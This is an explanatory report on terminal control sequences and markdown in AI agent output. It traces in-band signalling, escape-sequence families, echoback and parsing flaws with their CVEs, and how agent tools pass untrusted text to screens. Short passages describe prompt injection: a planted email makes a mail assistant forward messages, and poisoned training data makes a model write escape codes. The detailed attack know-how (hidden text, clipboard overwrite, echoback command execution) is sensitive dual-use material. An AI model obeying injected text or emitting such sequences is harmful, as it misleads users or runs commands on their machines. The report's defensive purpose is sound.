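# Terminal control sequences and active markdown in AI agent output

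## Control sequences, terminals and renderers

A control sequence is a run of characters that a display program carries out as an instruction instead of showing. The best-known ones are for the terminal, the text window where programmers and administrators type commands and read the results. Some colour the text or move the cursor, while others change things outside the text, such as the window's title. Chat windows have a rough equivalent in markdown, a notation for formatting plain text, in which a few punctuation marks can produce a link or load a picture. AI agents now write much of what appears in these displays, or copy it from web pages, files and other programs that anybody may have written.

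Text that a program only displays can still trigger actions, because content and instructions reach the display program through one channel and the program has to tell them apart by their form. Engineers call this in-band signalling, and the usual example is the telephone network. In the 1960s, AT&T's switches took commands as tones on the same line that carried callers' voices. A 2,600-hertz tone, which a toy whistle from a cereal box happened to produce, was enough to get free calls from a pay phone. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts that AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but could not fix the vulnerability while voices and commands shared a line. Signaling System 7 fixed it in the 1980s by moving the commands to a separate channel.

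Terminals never went through that change. They descend from the teletypewriter, an electric typewriter whose only connection was a wire, so the codes for letters had to travel with the codes for returning the carriage or ringing the bell. *Terminally Owned*, a 2023 talk by the security researcher David Leadbeater, dates both ASCII, the American code that gives each letter and digit a number, and the Teletype Model 33, one of the first machines to use it, to 1963. ASCII reserves its first 32 numbers for controls. Number 27, escape, makes the receiver read the characters after it as a command, so a small code can express a very large number of commands. Leadbeater traces the idea to proposals from the early 1960s, one of them by the computer scientist Bob Bemer.

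Screens gave engineers more to control, such as where the cursor is and which part of the page to erase. The European standards body ECMA issued its first standard for such commands, ECMA-48, in 1976. The American standard, ANSI X3.64, is dated 1979. An international text, ISO 6429, grew out of ECMA-48 and contributions from the American committee, according to the second edition of ECMA-48 (ECMA, 1979). The VT100, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) released in 1978, settled everyday practice.

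The DEC terminals are gone, but their command language is still in use. xterm, iTerm2 and Windows Terminal are terminal emulators, programs that do in software what the DEC machines did, and Leadbeater's longer write-up on dgl.cx calls the VT series their de facto standard. Commands also still travel in-band, in the same stream as the text. ECMA's *Control Functions for Coded Character Sets* (1991), the fifth edition of ECMA-48, describes its functions as intended for use "embedded in character-coded data". The same clause allows for a device that needs to show a symbol for a control function as well as perform it, so the idea of making these codes visible dates back to at least 1991.

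### The pseudoterminal

A program in a terminal window communicates with the emulator through a pseudoterminal, a software replacement for the cable that once connected a physical terminal to a computer. Linux man-pages' *pty(7)* defines it as a pair of virtual devices with a two-way channel between them. The emulator uses one end. The shell, which reads and runs typed commands, or whatever program it has started, uses the other. The emulator receives what the program writes and draws it on the screen. Anything the emulator writes reaches the program as though somebody had typed it.

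Terminal emulators send more than keystrokes. For example, ECMA-48 includes a request for the cursor's position, and the terminal's reply travels along the same path as the keystrokes. Nothing in the channel marks which characters came from a person, so the terminal's replies can become a hazard, which Leadbeater calls echoback.

Developers have added many functions to this channel over the years. *"cat readme.txt" is not safe in iTerm2* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a feature of iTerm2, a terminal emulator for the Mac, that helps users work on remote machines. iTerm2 places a small helper script on the remote machine and exchanges messages with it about directories, file uploads and commands to run. These messages are control sequences mixed into the ordinary text of the session, with no separate network connection.

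### The families of control sequence

ECMA-48 names each code by its column and row in a table of sixteen rows. Escape is 01/11, or 1 × 16 + 11 = 27, which programmers more often write in hexadecimal as 1B. The families of control sequences relevant here differ in how they begin and end.

| Family | Beginning | End | Typical use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single control characters (C0) | One code from 0 to 31 | The one character is the whole command | Bell, backspace, tab, new line |
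| C1 controls | Escape and one character from 64 to 95, or a single byte from 128 to 159 | Complete in itself, or opens one of the longer forms below | Next line; opening a longer sequence |
| Display commands (CSI, control sequence introducer) | Escape and a left square bracket, or byte 155 | A final byte from 64 to 126 | Colour, cursor movement, erasing, some queries |
| Operating-system commands (OSC) | Escape and a right square bracket, or byte 157 | A string terminator | Window title and other matters outside the text |
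| Device strings (DCS, device control string) | Escape and a capital P, or byte 144 | A string terminator | Commands to the device, status reports from it |

ECMA reserves the term "control sequence" for the CSI family, while security writers use it for every family. A CSI sequence consists of an introducer, optional parameter bytes (48 to 63, which include the digits), optional intermediate bytes (32 to 47) and one final byte, in that order. The final byte ends the sequence and, with any intermediate bytes, identifies the command.

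The ECMA standard defines how OSC and DCS strings begin and end but leaves their contents to the operating system or to an agreement between sender and receiver. Terminal developers have used this freedom to add functions that no standard describes, including most of the ones that cause trouble.

Neither ECMA-48 nor ANSI X3.64 specifies how a terminal must handle a malformed sequence. xterm returns to its initial state, according to its reference manual, *XTerm Control Sequences* (Moy, Gildea and Dickey, 2025). Even the Linux console uses malformed sequences. Those that set its colour palette have no terminator, and xterm has a special setting to handle them. Terminals may therefore differ in where they end a malformed sequence and resume ordinary text. Partly for this reason, Leadbeater asks terminal developers to copy the VT100's error handling exactly.

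The single-byte C1 forms predate UTF-8, the encoding that most text now uses. UTF-8 uses bytes 128 to 159 within longer characters; the second byte of À, for example, is 128. A terminal that treated every such byte as a command would garble ordinary French. xterm interprets its input only once, so a C1 code produced by decoding UTF-8 has no effect. Leadbeater found in 2023 that Kitty, WezTerm and the terminals built on the VTE library did accept C1 controls in UTF-8 text by default, and advised against using them with untrusted data. On a terminal that accepts these controls, a filter that checks only for the escape character is incomplete.

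### One sequence, byte by byte

The sequence that turns text red is a CSI sequence of five bytes.

| Byte (hexadecimal) | Character | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | Escape | Announces a command |
| 5B | `[` | With escape, forms the introducer CSI |
| 33 | `3` | First digit of the parameter |
| 31 | `1` | Second digit; 31 stands for "red display" |
| 6D | `m` | Final byte; selects the command "set the appearance of text" |

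The terminal changes its state instead of printing these five bytes, and shows the text that follows in red until another command of the same kind changes the colour. Parameter 0 restores the default. Four of the five bytes are ordinary printable characters. Without the first byte, the terminal prints `[31m`, which many people have seen in badly processed log files. Leadbeater uses this colour code as a probe. If a program shows a name containing it in red, the program has let a control sequence through.

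### Raw characters, spellings and invisible characters

The escape character has no printed form, so programmers write it as `\e`, `\033`, `\x1B`, or, in JSON (a text format for exchanging data between programs), `\u001b`. If a bug report contains `\u001b[31m`, a terminal will print it as ten ordinary characters. The text becomes a command only after a program decodes the first six characters into the single byte 1B and sends the result to a terminal.

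When an agent's tool sends an escape character in JSON, it must write the character as text, such as `\u001b`, because JSON forbids the raw character inside a string. The receiving program routinely converts that text back to the raw byte, so inspecting the output before this conversion reveals different text than inspecting it afterward. On Unix systems, the file-printing command `cat -v` does the reverse, showing a raw escape character as the visible, harmless text `^[`.

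Invisible Unicode characters are a different problem from control sequences, though people often discuss the two together. Unicode, the worldwide catalogue of characters, includes some with no visible form and some that reverse the direction in which a line reads. In 2021 Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson showed that the direction characters can make program code look different from what a computer will run, an attack they named Trojan Source. Invisible "tag" characters can spell out a message that a language model can read but a person cannot see. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), an essay from Austria's computer emergency response team, CERT.at, lists this method among the tricks that people have used against AI assistants. These characters deceive whoever reads the text by hiding or rearranging letters, but they cannot make the terminal write to the clipboard or send a reply, so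 a filter for one problem does not deal with the other.

### Markdown, agent tools and prompt injection

A markdown renderer, like a terminal, follows instructions embedded in the text it displays. It turns asterisks into bold type and a certain arrangement of brackets into a link. For an image, the text contains only an address, and the renderer, or the browser behind it, may fetch the picture from that address without the reader clicking anything. Markdown cannot move a cursor, and a terminal that receives raw markdown just prints the punctuation, so the danger of a piece of text depends on which program displays it.

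A language model by itself only produces text. An agent tool is the program around the model that runs its commands and shows its output. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are agent tools that work in a terminal. When the model requests a command, a file or a web page, the text that comes back is called a tool result. Many agent tools also connect to outside services through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each service supplies tool metadata, meaning the names, titles and descriptions of what it offers. The model receives this metadata, and the user may also see it, for example in a request for permission.

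Prompt injection is text within the material a model reads that the model follows as if its user had written it. For example, an email might tell an AI mail assistant to forward other emails, and the assistant might do so. Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, regard prompt injection as the first step of a longer attack. One possible later step is getting a control sequence onto the user's screen. Prompt injection has the same root cause as the telephone whistle, but Schneier on Security argues that the telephone company's remedy can't be applied to models, which are useful precisely because their input changes what they do.

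CERT.at notes that a program can recognise and disarm code in a formal language such as SQL or Python, while an instruction in English looks like any other English text. Terminal control sequences are also easier to detect than English instructions, because each one must begin with a byte from a short, known list. An agent tool can therefore check every character for these bytes before it reaches the screen, even if the tool cannot reliably stop its model from following a stranger's instructions.

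### From source to display

Text can take two routes through an agent tool:

```
through the model:  source → agent tool → model → agent tool → display
past the model:     source → agent tool → display
```

On the first route, the model reads the source and writes its own output, which may repeat a control sequence from the source or contain a new one. On the second route, the agent tool shows the user a tool result, a file name or an MCP description unchanged. Training the model more carefully doesn't make this second route safer, because the model has no influence on what appears, even if it has read the text.

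Untrusted text can enter through files, web pages, command output and replies from outside services. It can also enter through tool metadata, which is easier to overlook because it looks like part of the program even though another party wrote it. The attack can also start well before the conversation. MITRE's *CWE-150* gives the example of an attacker who plants material in a model's training data so that the model later writes escape codes to a user's terminal. The text may be displayed in a terminal, a markdown renderer, or a log viewer opened weeks later.

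CWE-150, "Improper Neutralization of Escape, Meta, or Control Sequences", is the entry for this weakness in the Common Weakness Enumeration. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains this list of types of flaw, which is separate from the CVE list of individual flaws in particular products. CWE-150 applies when a product passes input from one component to another without correctly neutralizing elements that the second component could interpret as such sequences. Neutralizing them means removing them or turning them into visible characters. The entry dates from 2006, and in April 2026 MITRE added the alternative name "ANSI injection", the example with an AI agent, and advice on language models. Most of its examples of actual flaws concern older carriers such as mail programs, log files and file displays. In one example, a JavaScript-based application removed the escape sequences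 from a file name when it asked the user for approval, but the real name still contained them, so the user could grant access to the wrong file. None of the examples concerns markdown.

Under this definition, the fault lies in the program in the middle, which here is the agent tool. The definition does not specify when passing raw bytes along is a fault. For example, `cat` prints a file byte for byte, and programs rely on that. Leadbeater's test is whether the user could reasonably expect the program to neutralize what it prints. By that test, passing raw bytes along is harder to justify for an agent tool than for `cat`, at least when the tool asks a user to approve a command based on the text on the screen.

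## What terminals do when a sequence works as designed

A terminal can mislead its user, or act without the user's knowledge, even when it works as designed. *Terminal Emulator Security Issues* (2003), by H D Moore of the security company Digital Defense, collects ways to abuse the terminals of the day and describes all of them as "documented features". Terminal developers have since removed some of these features or switched them off by default, but others remain on because ordinary programs need them. In each case below, the outsider can get text onto the user's screen but has no other access to the user's computer.

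### Hiding, overwriting and erasing text

Programs colour their output so that errors stand out, and xterm, like practically every terminal, applies colour commands by default. Text in the same colour as its background is invisible, and some terminals also support an attribute that conceals characters. Either method lets an outsider put words in the window that the user can't see but may copy by accident. However, Moore could not hide text in the 2003 version of PuTTY, a terminal for Windows, because it supported neither the concealing attribute nor changes to the text colour.

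Cursor movement lets a program update part of the screen, as a progress bar or a text editor does. It also lets an outsider write over existing text, so the user sees only the final state. terminfo.dev's overview *Terminal Security* describes a log entry that moves the cursor up and erases the preceding lines when an administrator displays the file. Terminals can't sensibly disable cursor movement, because text editors would stop working.

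The backspace character can also disguise text without an escape sequence, so a filter that removes only the escape character would not stop it. Leadbeater demonstrated this with a short script that appears to print "good" when displayed but prints "evil" when run. The `less` program, which Git uses by default to page through code changes, also acts on backspaces. It has an option that makes control characters visible, but the option does the same to tabs, and Leadbeater considers it generally unusable for source code.

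Erase commands clear the screen for a new display. An outsider can use them to remove a warning, or the context that would make the next line look suspicious. Scrolling back may not recover the text, because xterm has extended erase commands that delete the saved lines above the visible screen. Its manual lists these commands as enabled by default.

All these effects change the display but leave the source intact. Opening the same log with `cat -v` shows every entry, along with the sequences that hid some of them. The danger arises when a person makes decisions from the screen alone, as in Johann Rehberger's later demonstrations with language models.

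### The window and its title

Shells and remote-login programs set the window title to show the current directory or machine name. An outsider can put a false path or machine name there, and an administrator with several windows open might then type a command into the wrong one. xterm and the newer terminal Alacritty both allow title changes by default. terminfo.dev rates the risk as low and advises users not to rely on the title to identify the machine they are on. Moore had also seen little danger in setting the title, but he was concerned about a companion sequence that makes the terminal send the title back as input. Most terminals now block this.

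xterm can also move, resize, minimise or lower its own window when the text contains the right sequence. Its manual warns that scripts can abuse each of these operations. Even so, the default settings block only a short list that the manual calls "dangerous", which includes reading the title and using the clipboard.

Debian, a widely used version of Linux, is stricter. After a discussion with its security team, Julien Cristau wrote a patch, *902_windowops.diff*, that makes Debian's copy of xterm block all the window operations. Two people running the same version of xterm can therefore have different protection, depending on who packaged it.

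### Links whose text differs from their address

OSC 8 turns terminal text into web-style links. The sequence supplies an address, and the text after it links to that address until another sequence ends or replaces the link. A compiler can use OSC 8 to link an error message to the faulty line, and Git can use it to link a change to its web page. GNOME Terminal and iTerm2 introduced the sequence in spring 2017.

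In an OSC 8 hyperlink, the visible text and the address are independent, so the word "Google" can lead to any site. This allows ordinary phishing in a place where users may not expect it. The user still has to open the link. Terminals typically underline it and open it on a click or Control-click, according to terminfo.dev's *Hyperlinks (OSC 8)*. Most also show the real address when the user hovers over the link.

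terminfo.dev's *Operating System Commands (OSC)*, a comparison of terminals with results from May 2026, lists Ghostty, iTerm2, WezTerm and foot among the many that support OSC 8. Apple's Terminal does not. A terminal without support should discard the address and print only the visible text, so the user has nothing to click.

PuTTY's developers have refused to add OSC 8 hyperlinks and gave the request the priority "never". They object to Egmont Koblinger's argument in the specification that OSC 8 adds nothing that web browsing doesn't already involve and so "doesn't have security aspects to worry about". They reply that cautious users trust a browser less than a terminal and use the terminal to check things they have seen on the web, so matching the browser's security is not enough.

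The two sides agree in part. The specification also mentions that a malicious address might exploit another program on the user's computer that has registered to open a special type of link. It suggests that terminals show the address before opening it, require more than a simple click and perhaps ask for confirmation. PuTTY's developers see one advantage in OSC 8, because it marks exactly where an address begins and ends, whereas a terminal that turns visible addresses into links has to guess. They would consider a version that stores the address and shows it in full for the user to copy by hand.

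Showing a link's address on hover answers much of the PuTTY developers' objection, provided that the user looks at it. It does less for the users those developers are concerned about, who have learned to trust terminal text as it appears.

### The clipboard

A text editor running on a remote server cannot directly access the clipboard on the user's laptop, but it can use OSC 52 to send copied text through the terminal. The editor encodes the text in base64, which represents any data with a small set of ordinary characters. The terminal then decodes the text and places it on the clipboard, according to xterm's control sequence reference. A program can also use OSC 52 to request the clipboard's current contents, which the terminal sends back.

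A sequence that writes to the clipboard lets an outsider replace what the user last copied. In most terminals that allow this, it works even while the window is in the background. The harm depends on where the user pastes next. Many current shells use "bracketed paste", in which the terminal marks pasted text so that the shell can hold it until the user presses Enter. This gives a user who looks at the command line a chance to notice the change. Bracketed paste doesn't protect a user who pastes a web address or an account number into another application. Warp, a terminal with a built-in AI agent, has also had a clipboard flaw.

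Clipboards often hold passwords and access tokens, which a program could obtain by reading them. The terminal sends its reply to the program at the other end of the connection, so an attacker who controls the server receives it, but an outsider who has only planted text in a file does not. In Leadbeater's 2023 demonstration, an attacker with high privileges on a remote machine watched the clipboard of a user who had logged in. Most terminals block reading and allow writing by default. This protects well against a hostile server but less well against hostile text, because an attack through planted text needs only write access.

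xterm's defaults have changed since Leadbeater's survey. In 2023 the version from xterm's own developer still allowed reading, though Debian, Red Hat and OpenBSD had switched it off in theirs. Debian's *902_windowops.diff*, in an older form, preserves the original list of blocked operations. It included writing to the clipboard but not reading from it, the reverse of what most terminals do. The current manual lists both as blocked.

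| Terminal | Writing to the clipboard, by default | Reading from it, by default |
|---|---|---|
| xterm | Blocks | Blocks |
| Ghostty | Allows | Asks the user |
| iTerm2 | Allows, or asks the user (accounts differ) | Blocks |
| kitty | Allows | Blocks |
| WezTerm | Allows | Blocks |
| Apple's Terminal | Blocks | Blocks |

The row for xterm comes from its manual and the one for Ghostty from documentation published by Mintlify. The others follow terminfo.dev, which is inconsistent about iTerm2. Its security overview lists iTerm2 as allowing writes, but its *OSC 52 clipboard write* lists iTerm2 as asking first. The overview also lists Ghostty as blocking reads, although Ghostty's setting is to ask, so "blocks" may also mean a prompt for kitty and WezTerm. Kitty's *Copying all data types to the clipboard* describes a newer protocol that explicitly supports asking the user's permission and telling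 the program that the user refused.

A few terminals let a program request a checksum, a number calculated from the characters in part of the screen. A hostile server could request it for one character at a time to work out what was on the screen before the user logged in. Leadbeater found that the terminals with this function either prompted the user or had it switched off, and xterm's current list blocks it. Leadbeater recommends enabling it only for automated tests of terminals, where it is useful.

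### The name lookup in Apple's Terminal

OSC 7 gives the terminal the user's current directory, so that a new tab can open there. The sequence contains the directory as a file address that includes a machine name, because the user may be logged in to another computer. *OSC 8*, a Japanese explanation of these sequences, repeats an account that Apple first built OSC 7 into its Terminal.

Leadbeater found in 2023 that Apple's Terminal appears to check whether the name is local by looking it up in DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. The terminal therefore sends a network request as soon as it displays the text, without a click or any visible sign. Whoever runs the DNS server for that name can see the request.

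An outsider could plant such a sequence in a log to learn whether anybody displays the log without neutralizing the sequence. An attacker on a server with no internet connection could also send information out by writing it into the machine name, which the user's Mac would then look up. A complete DNS name can hold about 250 characters, enough for a password or an access key.

Many other terminals accept OSC 7, but Leadbeater reported the lookup only in Apple's, and Apple may have changed it since 2023. OSC 7 can work without the lookup. Under the OSC 8 specification, which also covers file addresses with machine names, terminals should compare the name with the computer's own, which requires no network request.

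### Freezing and flooding

In 1994 the hacker magazine *Phrack* printed a program called `flash.c`, which flooded another user's terminal with control sequences. It sent them through `talk`, an early chat system that could write to a user's terminal at any time to announce a chat request. The sequences repeatedly reset the terminal, filled the screen with a test pattern and reversed the colours, making the display flash too much to work on. They also switched the terminal to the VT100's line-drawing characters, which programs use to draw frames and tables, so ordinary words appeared as fragments of boxes. Moore still called the program "ever-popular" nine years later.

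Few people use `talk` now, but the sequences have the same effect if they arrive another way. Leadbeater published a short simulation in 2023 and described the result as expected behaviour for this kind of terminal. Users can usually recover by resetting the terminal or closing the window.

Some short sequences take a lot of memory or processing to carry out. One standard command repeats a character a given number of times, and a very large number made iTerm2 run out of memory until its developer fixed the problem. Eviatar Gerzi, a researcher at the security company CyberArk, found that very rapid title changes could freeze the entire Windows desktop, because each change required a resource-intensive system operation. The line between a designed effect and a bug is unclear in these cases, because the terminal carries out exactly the command it received but without a sensible limit.

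Leadbeater treats most such attacks as an inconvenience, but they can matter more during a break-in. Moore pointed out that freezing or crashing an administrator's terminal could keep the administrator from seeing later log entries.

### Does designed behaviour count as a vulnerability?

Leadbeater's test of what the user could reasonably expect gives different answers for the same bytes depending on which program prints them.

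The file viewer `cat` passes most easily, because other programs rely on its exact copies. People who want to see the control characters can use `cat -v`. The weak point is the word "reasonably", because many people use `cat` to inspect an unfamiliar file before running it, and some of them will not know that the file can control what they see.

The download tool `curl` is harder to judge. It also has to deliver exactly what the server sent, since users often save the result or pass it on. But `curl` does check for binary data before printing to a terminal, and users who have seen that check might assume it protects the screen. The check looks only for the zero byte and was never meant as a security measure. Under the test, `curl` seems excusable for printing content the user requested. A download tool would be harder to excuse if it put a server's raw text into its own status or error messages,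 because users assume those come from the tool itself.

A program that shows a summary has the least reason to print control sequences unchanged. `kubectl` is the command-line tool for Kubernetes, a system that runs software across many machines. Its `describe` command arranges information under headings, and some of that information comes from the software it describes. Readers expect each value to stay in its place and have no reason to think that one value can overwrite the others on the screen. Gerzi reported in 2021 that `kubectl` printed control sequences unchanged, and the flaw received a CVE number.

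Maintainers have often not treated these flaws as serious. *The Terminal Escapes* (G-Research, 2023), Leadbeater's shorter account of the survey, reports that `nslookup`, Microsoft's tool for DNS queries, often fails to neutralize special characters, and that Microsoft did not consider this a vulnerability. The Kubernetes project did not treat the `kubectl` flaw as serious and left it unfixed until Leadbeater wrote the fix himself. The maintainers of `top`, which lists running programs, were not very concerned that entries could be hidden, because Linux offers other ways to hide a program from such tools.

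They have a real argument, since the terminal has carried out a documented command and the program has displayed the data it received. Unless the terminal also has a flaw, the outsider can usually do no more than make the screen misleading. Fixing a few dozen terminals is also a better plan than fixing every program that prints text. Moore himself argued in 2003 that nobody can guarantee that every command-line tool will remove the sequences, so responsibility "should rest on the actual terminal emulator".

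Terminal developers have treated documented features as security problems. Several terminals once had a command that saved the contents of the screen to a file. xterm's developers disabled theirs over security concerns, and Eterm's developers did the same in 2002. xterm's developers later blocked reading the clipboard for similar reasons. Documentation shows what a developer intended, which may be quite different from what the user expects.

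Terminals also can't solve the whole problem, because a command to move the cursor looks the same whether it came from the user's editor or from a stranger's text that a program inserted into its output. The program that inserted the text could distinguish the two, so it makes sense to make that program responsible for colours, cursor movement and erasing, which terminals have to support. But few programs need clipboard access or name lookups, and the terminal can refuse them or ask the user, as several already do with the clipboard.

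Russell Coker (2026), in *Terminal Emulator Security*, sees no good solutions. He argues that displaying hostile data is part of a terminal's purpose because administrators have to read logs of attempted attacks. That is true for somebody who opens a raw log with `cat`, but a program that composes its own display can neutralize each piece of outside text before inserting it.

It is clearer how designed effects work than how much harm they have caused. Moore labelled his example of a break-in "fictitious", and Leadbeater's cases are demonstrations. The main argument for neutralizing these effects is that they work easily and a user can do little to notice them.

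An agent tool may run `cat` on the user's behalf and show the output among its own messages and permission requests. The user didn't choose to run `cat` and may not know that the agent did, so the agent tool is more like `kubectl`.

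## How displayed text has led to executed commands

On a terminal with a suitable flaw, an outsider's text can directly run a command with all the permissions of the user who displayed it, whereas a misleading screen does harm only if somebody acts on it. In most published flaws of this kind, the terminal sends text it received for display to the shell as if the user had typed it.

### Echoback, limited and full

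Echoback depends on a terminal reply that no program is waiting to read. When a text editor requests the cursor's position, it waits for the terminal's reply and reads it. But if the request comes from a file that the user displayed with `cat`, `cat` finishes without reading the reply, and the shell reads it as the start of a typed command.

Most replies are harmless. A cursor position reply contains only two numbers and leaves at most a few stray characters at the prompt. Echoback becomes dangerous when the outsider can choose text in the reply, for example because an earlier sequence stored it in the terminal. The danger depends mainly on whether that text can include control characters, such as the one the Enter key produces.

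In a limited echoback, the outsider can put a command on the user's command line, but the user still has to press Enter to run it. In a full echoback, as G-Research defines it, the outsider controls the terminal's whole reply, including any new lines, so the command runs as soon as the terminal displays the text.

Limited echoback is sometimes more dangerous than its definition suggests. A reply is itself a control sequence, and some shells treat the control characters in it as editing shortcuts. Even a reply with fixed wording can be useful to an attacker. Some replies contain a slash, and a Unix shell treats a word containing a slash as the path to a program. If the attacker has placed a program at that path, the shell may run it.

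A 2017 message on oss-sec, a mailing list about the security of open-source software, similarly distinguished terminals that could paste back arbitrary characters from status reports, which usually lacked a line feed and so needed the user's help. Święcki (2017), in *terminal emulators' processing of escape sequences*, described an exception in the terminal rxvt and its descendant rxvt-unicode, where one reply did send a new line to the shell. The maintainer of rxvt-unicode complained that the report contained too little information to assess, and guessed that somebody had discovered "for the hundredth time" that terminals do more than display text. The terminal reply received a CVE number in 2021.

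### Parsing faults and unescaped text

Displayed text can also run commands without any reply, for example through a parsing fault, in which the terminal mishandles a sequence and corrupts memory. Many terminals are written in C or similar languages, where a program that fails to check a length can write past the end of the memory it reserved. In 1999 Sebastian Wain reported such a fault in kvt, an early terminal for the KDE desktop, which an overlong window title could trigger. In 2022 Nick Black found one in xterm's support for Sixel, DEC's old image format. The format has a command to repeat part of an image, and xterm didn't check the number of repetitions.

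Parsing faults are still turning up. A June 2026 notice from Openwall (2026) describes a crash in tmux, a program that runs several terminal sessions in one window, as "potentially a security issue", though nobody had demonstrated an attack. Removing Sixel images at the wrong moment caused the crash. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-54057* lists two serious memory faults in kitty from May 2026, with severity scores of 9.8 and 8.8. To do more than crash the program, an attacker usually has to know a good deal about its memory, whereas an echoback works with ordinary text.

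Terminals can also pass part of a sequence to another program without escaping it (marking it as data). Leadbeater found that Windows Terminal did this with the current directory's name. When a user duplicated a tab running Linux, the terminal inserted the name into a command line. A quotation mark in the name ended the name early, and Windows ran what followed. Similarly, rxvt-unicode inserted text from a sequence for changing the background into a small Perl program without quoting it correctly. Carter Sande found a similar flaw in kitty's desktop notifications.

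Digital Defense reports that development versions of the terminal Eterm between February and May 2001 had a control sequence for running commands, so displayed text could execute a command without exploiting a flaw. The developers replaced the sequence before any official release.

### Title reporting and the 2003 paper

Leadbeater could find no detailed public account of echoback earlier than H D Moore's paper for Digital Defense. Moore wrote that people had already known for over ten years that hostile text could exploit a terminal. He wrote the paper to find out which current terminals were still vulnerable.

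Its main example was title reporting. One sequence sets the window's title and another makes the terminal send the title back, so anyone who can get both onto the screen can choose the reply. Most terminals did not allow a carriage return in the title, so the user had to press Enter to run the command. Moore thought an attacker could get the user to do this by making the command invisible and displaying a fake error message asking them to press Enter. PuTTY also sent the title back, but Moore found no way to hide the command there.

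A second problem was the "screen dump", a sequence that saved the window's contents to a file without any reply or keystroke. Eterm and rxvt both had it switched on. If the file already existed, rxvt refused to replace it, but Eterm deleted the old one first. An attacker who filled the screen with text could choose what the file contained, such as a web server script or a list of keys permitted to log in. The terminal created the file on the computer where it was running, even if the user was logged in to another machine.

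Moore tested nine terminal emulators and listed 16 CVE candidates, as provisional entries were then called. Nine of the candidates concern title reporting, and two concern screen dumps. Two more concern menus in rxvt and aterm that displayed text could alter, and two concern an endless loop in xterm and its Korean relative hanterm. The last concerns Apache's error log, which could carry control sequences to a screen.

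Not all of these 16 entries are confirmed flaws in the nine tested programs. Two of the title entries, for dtterm and uxterm, concern terminals missing from the paper's list of tested versions. The paper also lists aterm as both vulnerable to title reporting and safe. Michael Jennings, Eterm's developer, pointed this out on the mailing list where Moore of Digital Defense had announced the paper. Moore replied that aterm does not support the feature, so the aterm entry was a mistake. The gnome-terminal entry is also doubtful, since the paper lists version 2.0 as not vulnerable.

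Jennings switched off title reporting in Eterm, seeing no way to clean up the title without blocking possibly legitimate uses. Moore asked whether any program used the feature.

### The status request of 2008

Paul Szabo's report on xterm, from the end of 2008, described a full echoback. Programs can use a DEC terminal request, DECRQSS, to look up the current value of a setting. If xterm did not recognise the request, it replied that the request was invalid and repeated its text in the reply. That text could include new lines, so whatever an outsider had written there would run as a command. Szabo (2009), in *xterm*, compared the danger with that of title reporting and suggested that the text could arrive in the same ways, through an email or a system log that an administrator reads.

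Debian released a fix within days. Szabo's patch changed a few lines so that xterm repeated text only for valid requests. Debian's advisory, *New xterm packages fix remote code execution* (Weimer, 2009), called the problem a "design flaw".

Szabo had privately warned xterm's maintainers in March 2000, three years before Moore's paper. The 2008 report also listed several other sequences as possibly dangerous, including a pair that set the font and then requested its name. As a precaution, Debian disabled font changes, user-defined keys and a sequence that changes window properties. xterm's developers left the font sequences enabled. In 2022 Leadbeater showed that the font request was exploitable, but users of Debian's version had by then been protected from it for almost fourteen years.

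### The audit of 2022 and 2023

Leadbeater tested terminals for variants of these old flaws, concentrating on open-source programs. The audit produced twelve CVEs, ten in terminal emulators and two in other software.

| Program | What went wrong | Kind of flaw | CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConEmu | Sent back the window title, control characters included | Full echoback | CVE-2022-46387, CVE-2023-39150 |
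| iTerm2 | Repeated an invalid status request | Nearly full echoback | CVE-2022-45872 |
| mintty | Repeated an invalid status request | Full echoback | CVE-2022-47583 |
| SwiftTerm | Repeated an invalid status request | Full echoback | CVE-2022-23465 |
| xterm | Sent back the name of a font that did not exist | Limited echoback | CVE-2022-45063 |
| mintty | Sent back a font name exactly as received | Full echoback | CVE-2023-39726 |
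| xterm | Sent back a name stored in a graphics mode | Echoback | CVE-2023-40359 |
| Windows Terminal | Inserted a directory name into a command | Unescaped text | CVE-2022-44702 |
| rxvt-unicode | Inserted a background setting into Perl code | Unescaped text | CVE-2022-4170 |
| OpenBSD's console | Wrote outside its memory when parameters were too long | Parsing fault | CVE-2023-40216 |
| `less` | Misjudged where a hyperlink sequence ended | Incomplete neutralizing | CVE-2022-46663 |

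Eight of the ten emulator entries are echobacks. In five of those, a flaw from 2003 or 2008 recurred in another program. Some variants received no CVE. Moore's 2003 example worked unchanged in WezTerm, but the user still had to press Enter because WezTerm, like a VT100, ignores control characters in the title. Kitty had a limited version of the status-request flaw.

ConEmu's title reporting proved hard to fix without removing it. The developer first blocked only certain control characters in the reported title. One that was still allowed could make a common command-line editor accept the line, as Enter does, and this led to the second CVE. After the second fix, the command no longer ran by itself. Leadbeater had offered a patch to disable title reporting, but the developer kept the feature, and with it the limited echoback of 2003.

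The font flaw in xterm could let a limited echoback run a command without the Enter key. An attacker could choose only printable characters, but xterm could end its reply with a control character. If the user had the Zsh shell in vi mode, which copies the keys of the vi text editor, Zsh treated that character as a shortcut for expanding the text on the line, and the expansion could itself run a command. Leadbeater described vi mode as somewhat obscure but "not totally unknown".

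The flaw in `less` is different because `less` is the program that should have protected the terminal. It allows hyperlinks through and blocks most other control sequences, but it and most terminals used different rules for which characters end a hyperlink. After a malformed link, `less` treated the following text as part of the address, while the terminal interpreted it as new control sequences. Leadbeater combined this with the status-request flaw in mintty, the default terminal of Git for Windows. A user who viewed a project's history with `git log` would run a command that a stranger had hidden in a commit message.

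### Ghostty 1.0.0

Mitchell Hashimoto released Ghostty 1.0.0 on 26 December 2024. Leadbeater tested it with an automated tool, written after the audit to check terminals for known flaws, and found the title flaw of 2003. In *Déjà vu*, Leadbeater (2024) calls title setting useful but warns that any reply whose contents a user can control needs very careful thought. Version 1.0.1 turned title reporting off by default.

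INCIBE's *CVE-2024-56803* (2024), an entry from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the Ghostty flaw a medium score of 5.1 and states that the attacker must convince the user to press Enter. This understated the risk for many Zsh users, because Leadbeater's demonstration worked without that step when the shell was in vi mode. In vi mode, the Escape key switches the shell from accepting text to accepting editing commands. The terminal's reply begins with the same escape character, so the letters after it can operate the editor. Zsh turned on vi mode automatically for users whose preferred editor had "vi" in its name, until its developers removed that default after version 5.9. Bash users have to turn it on themselves.

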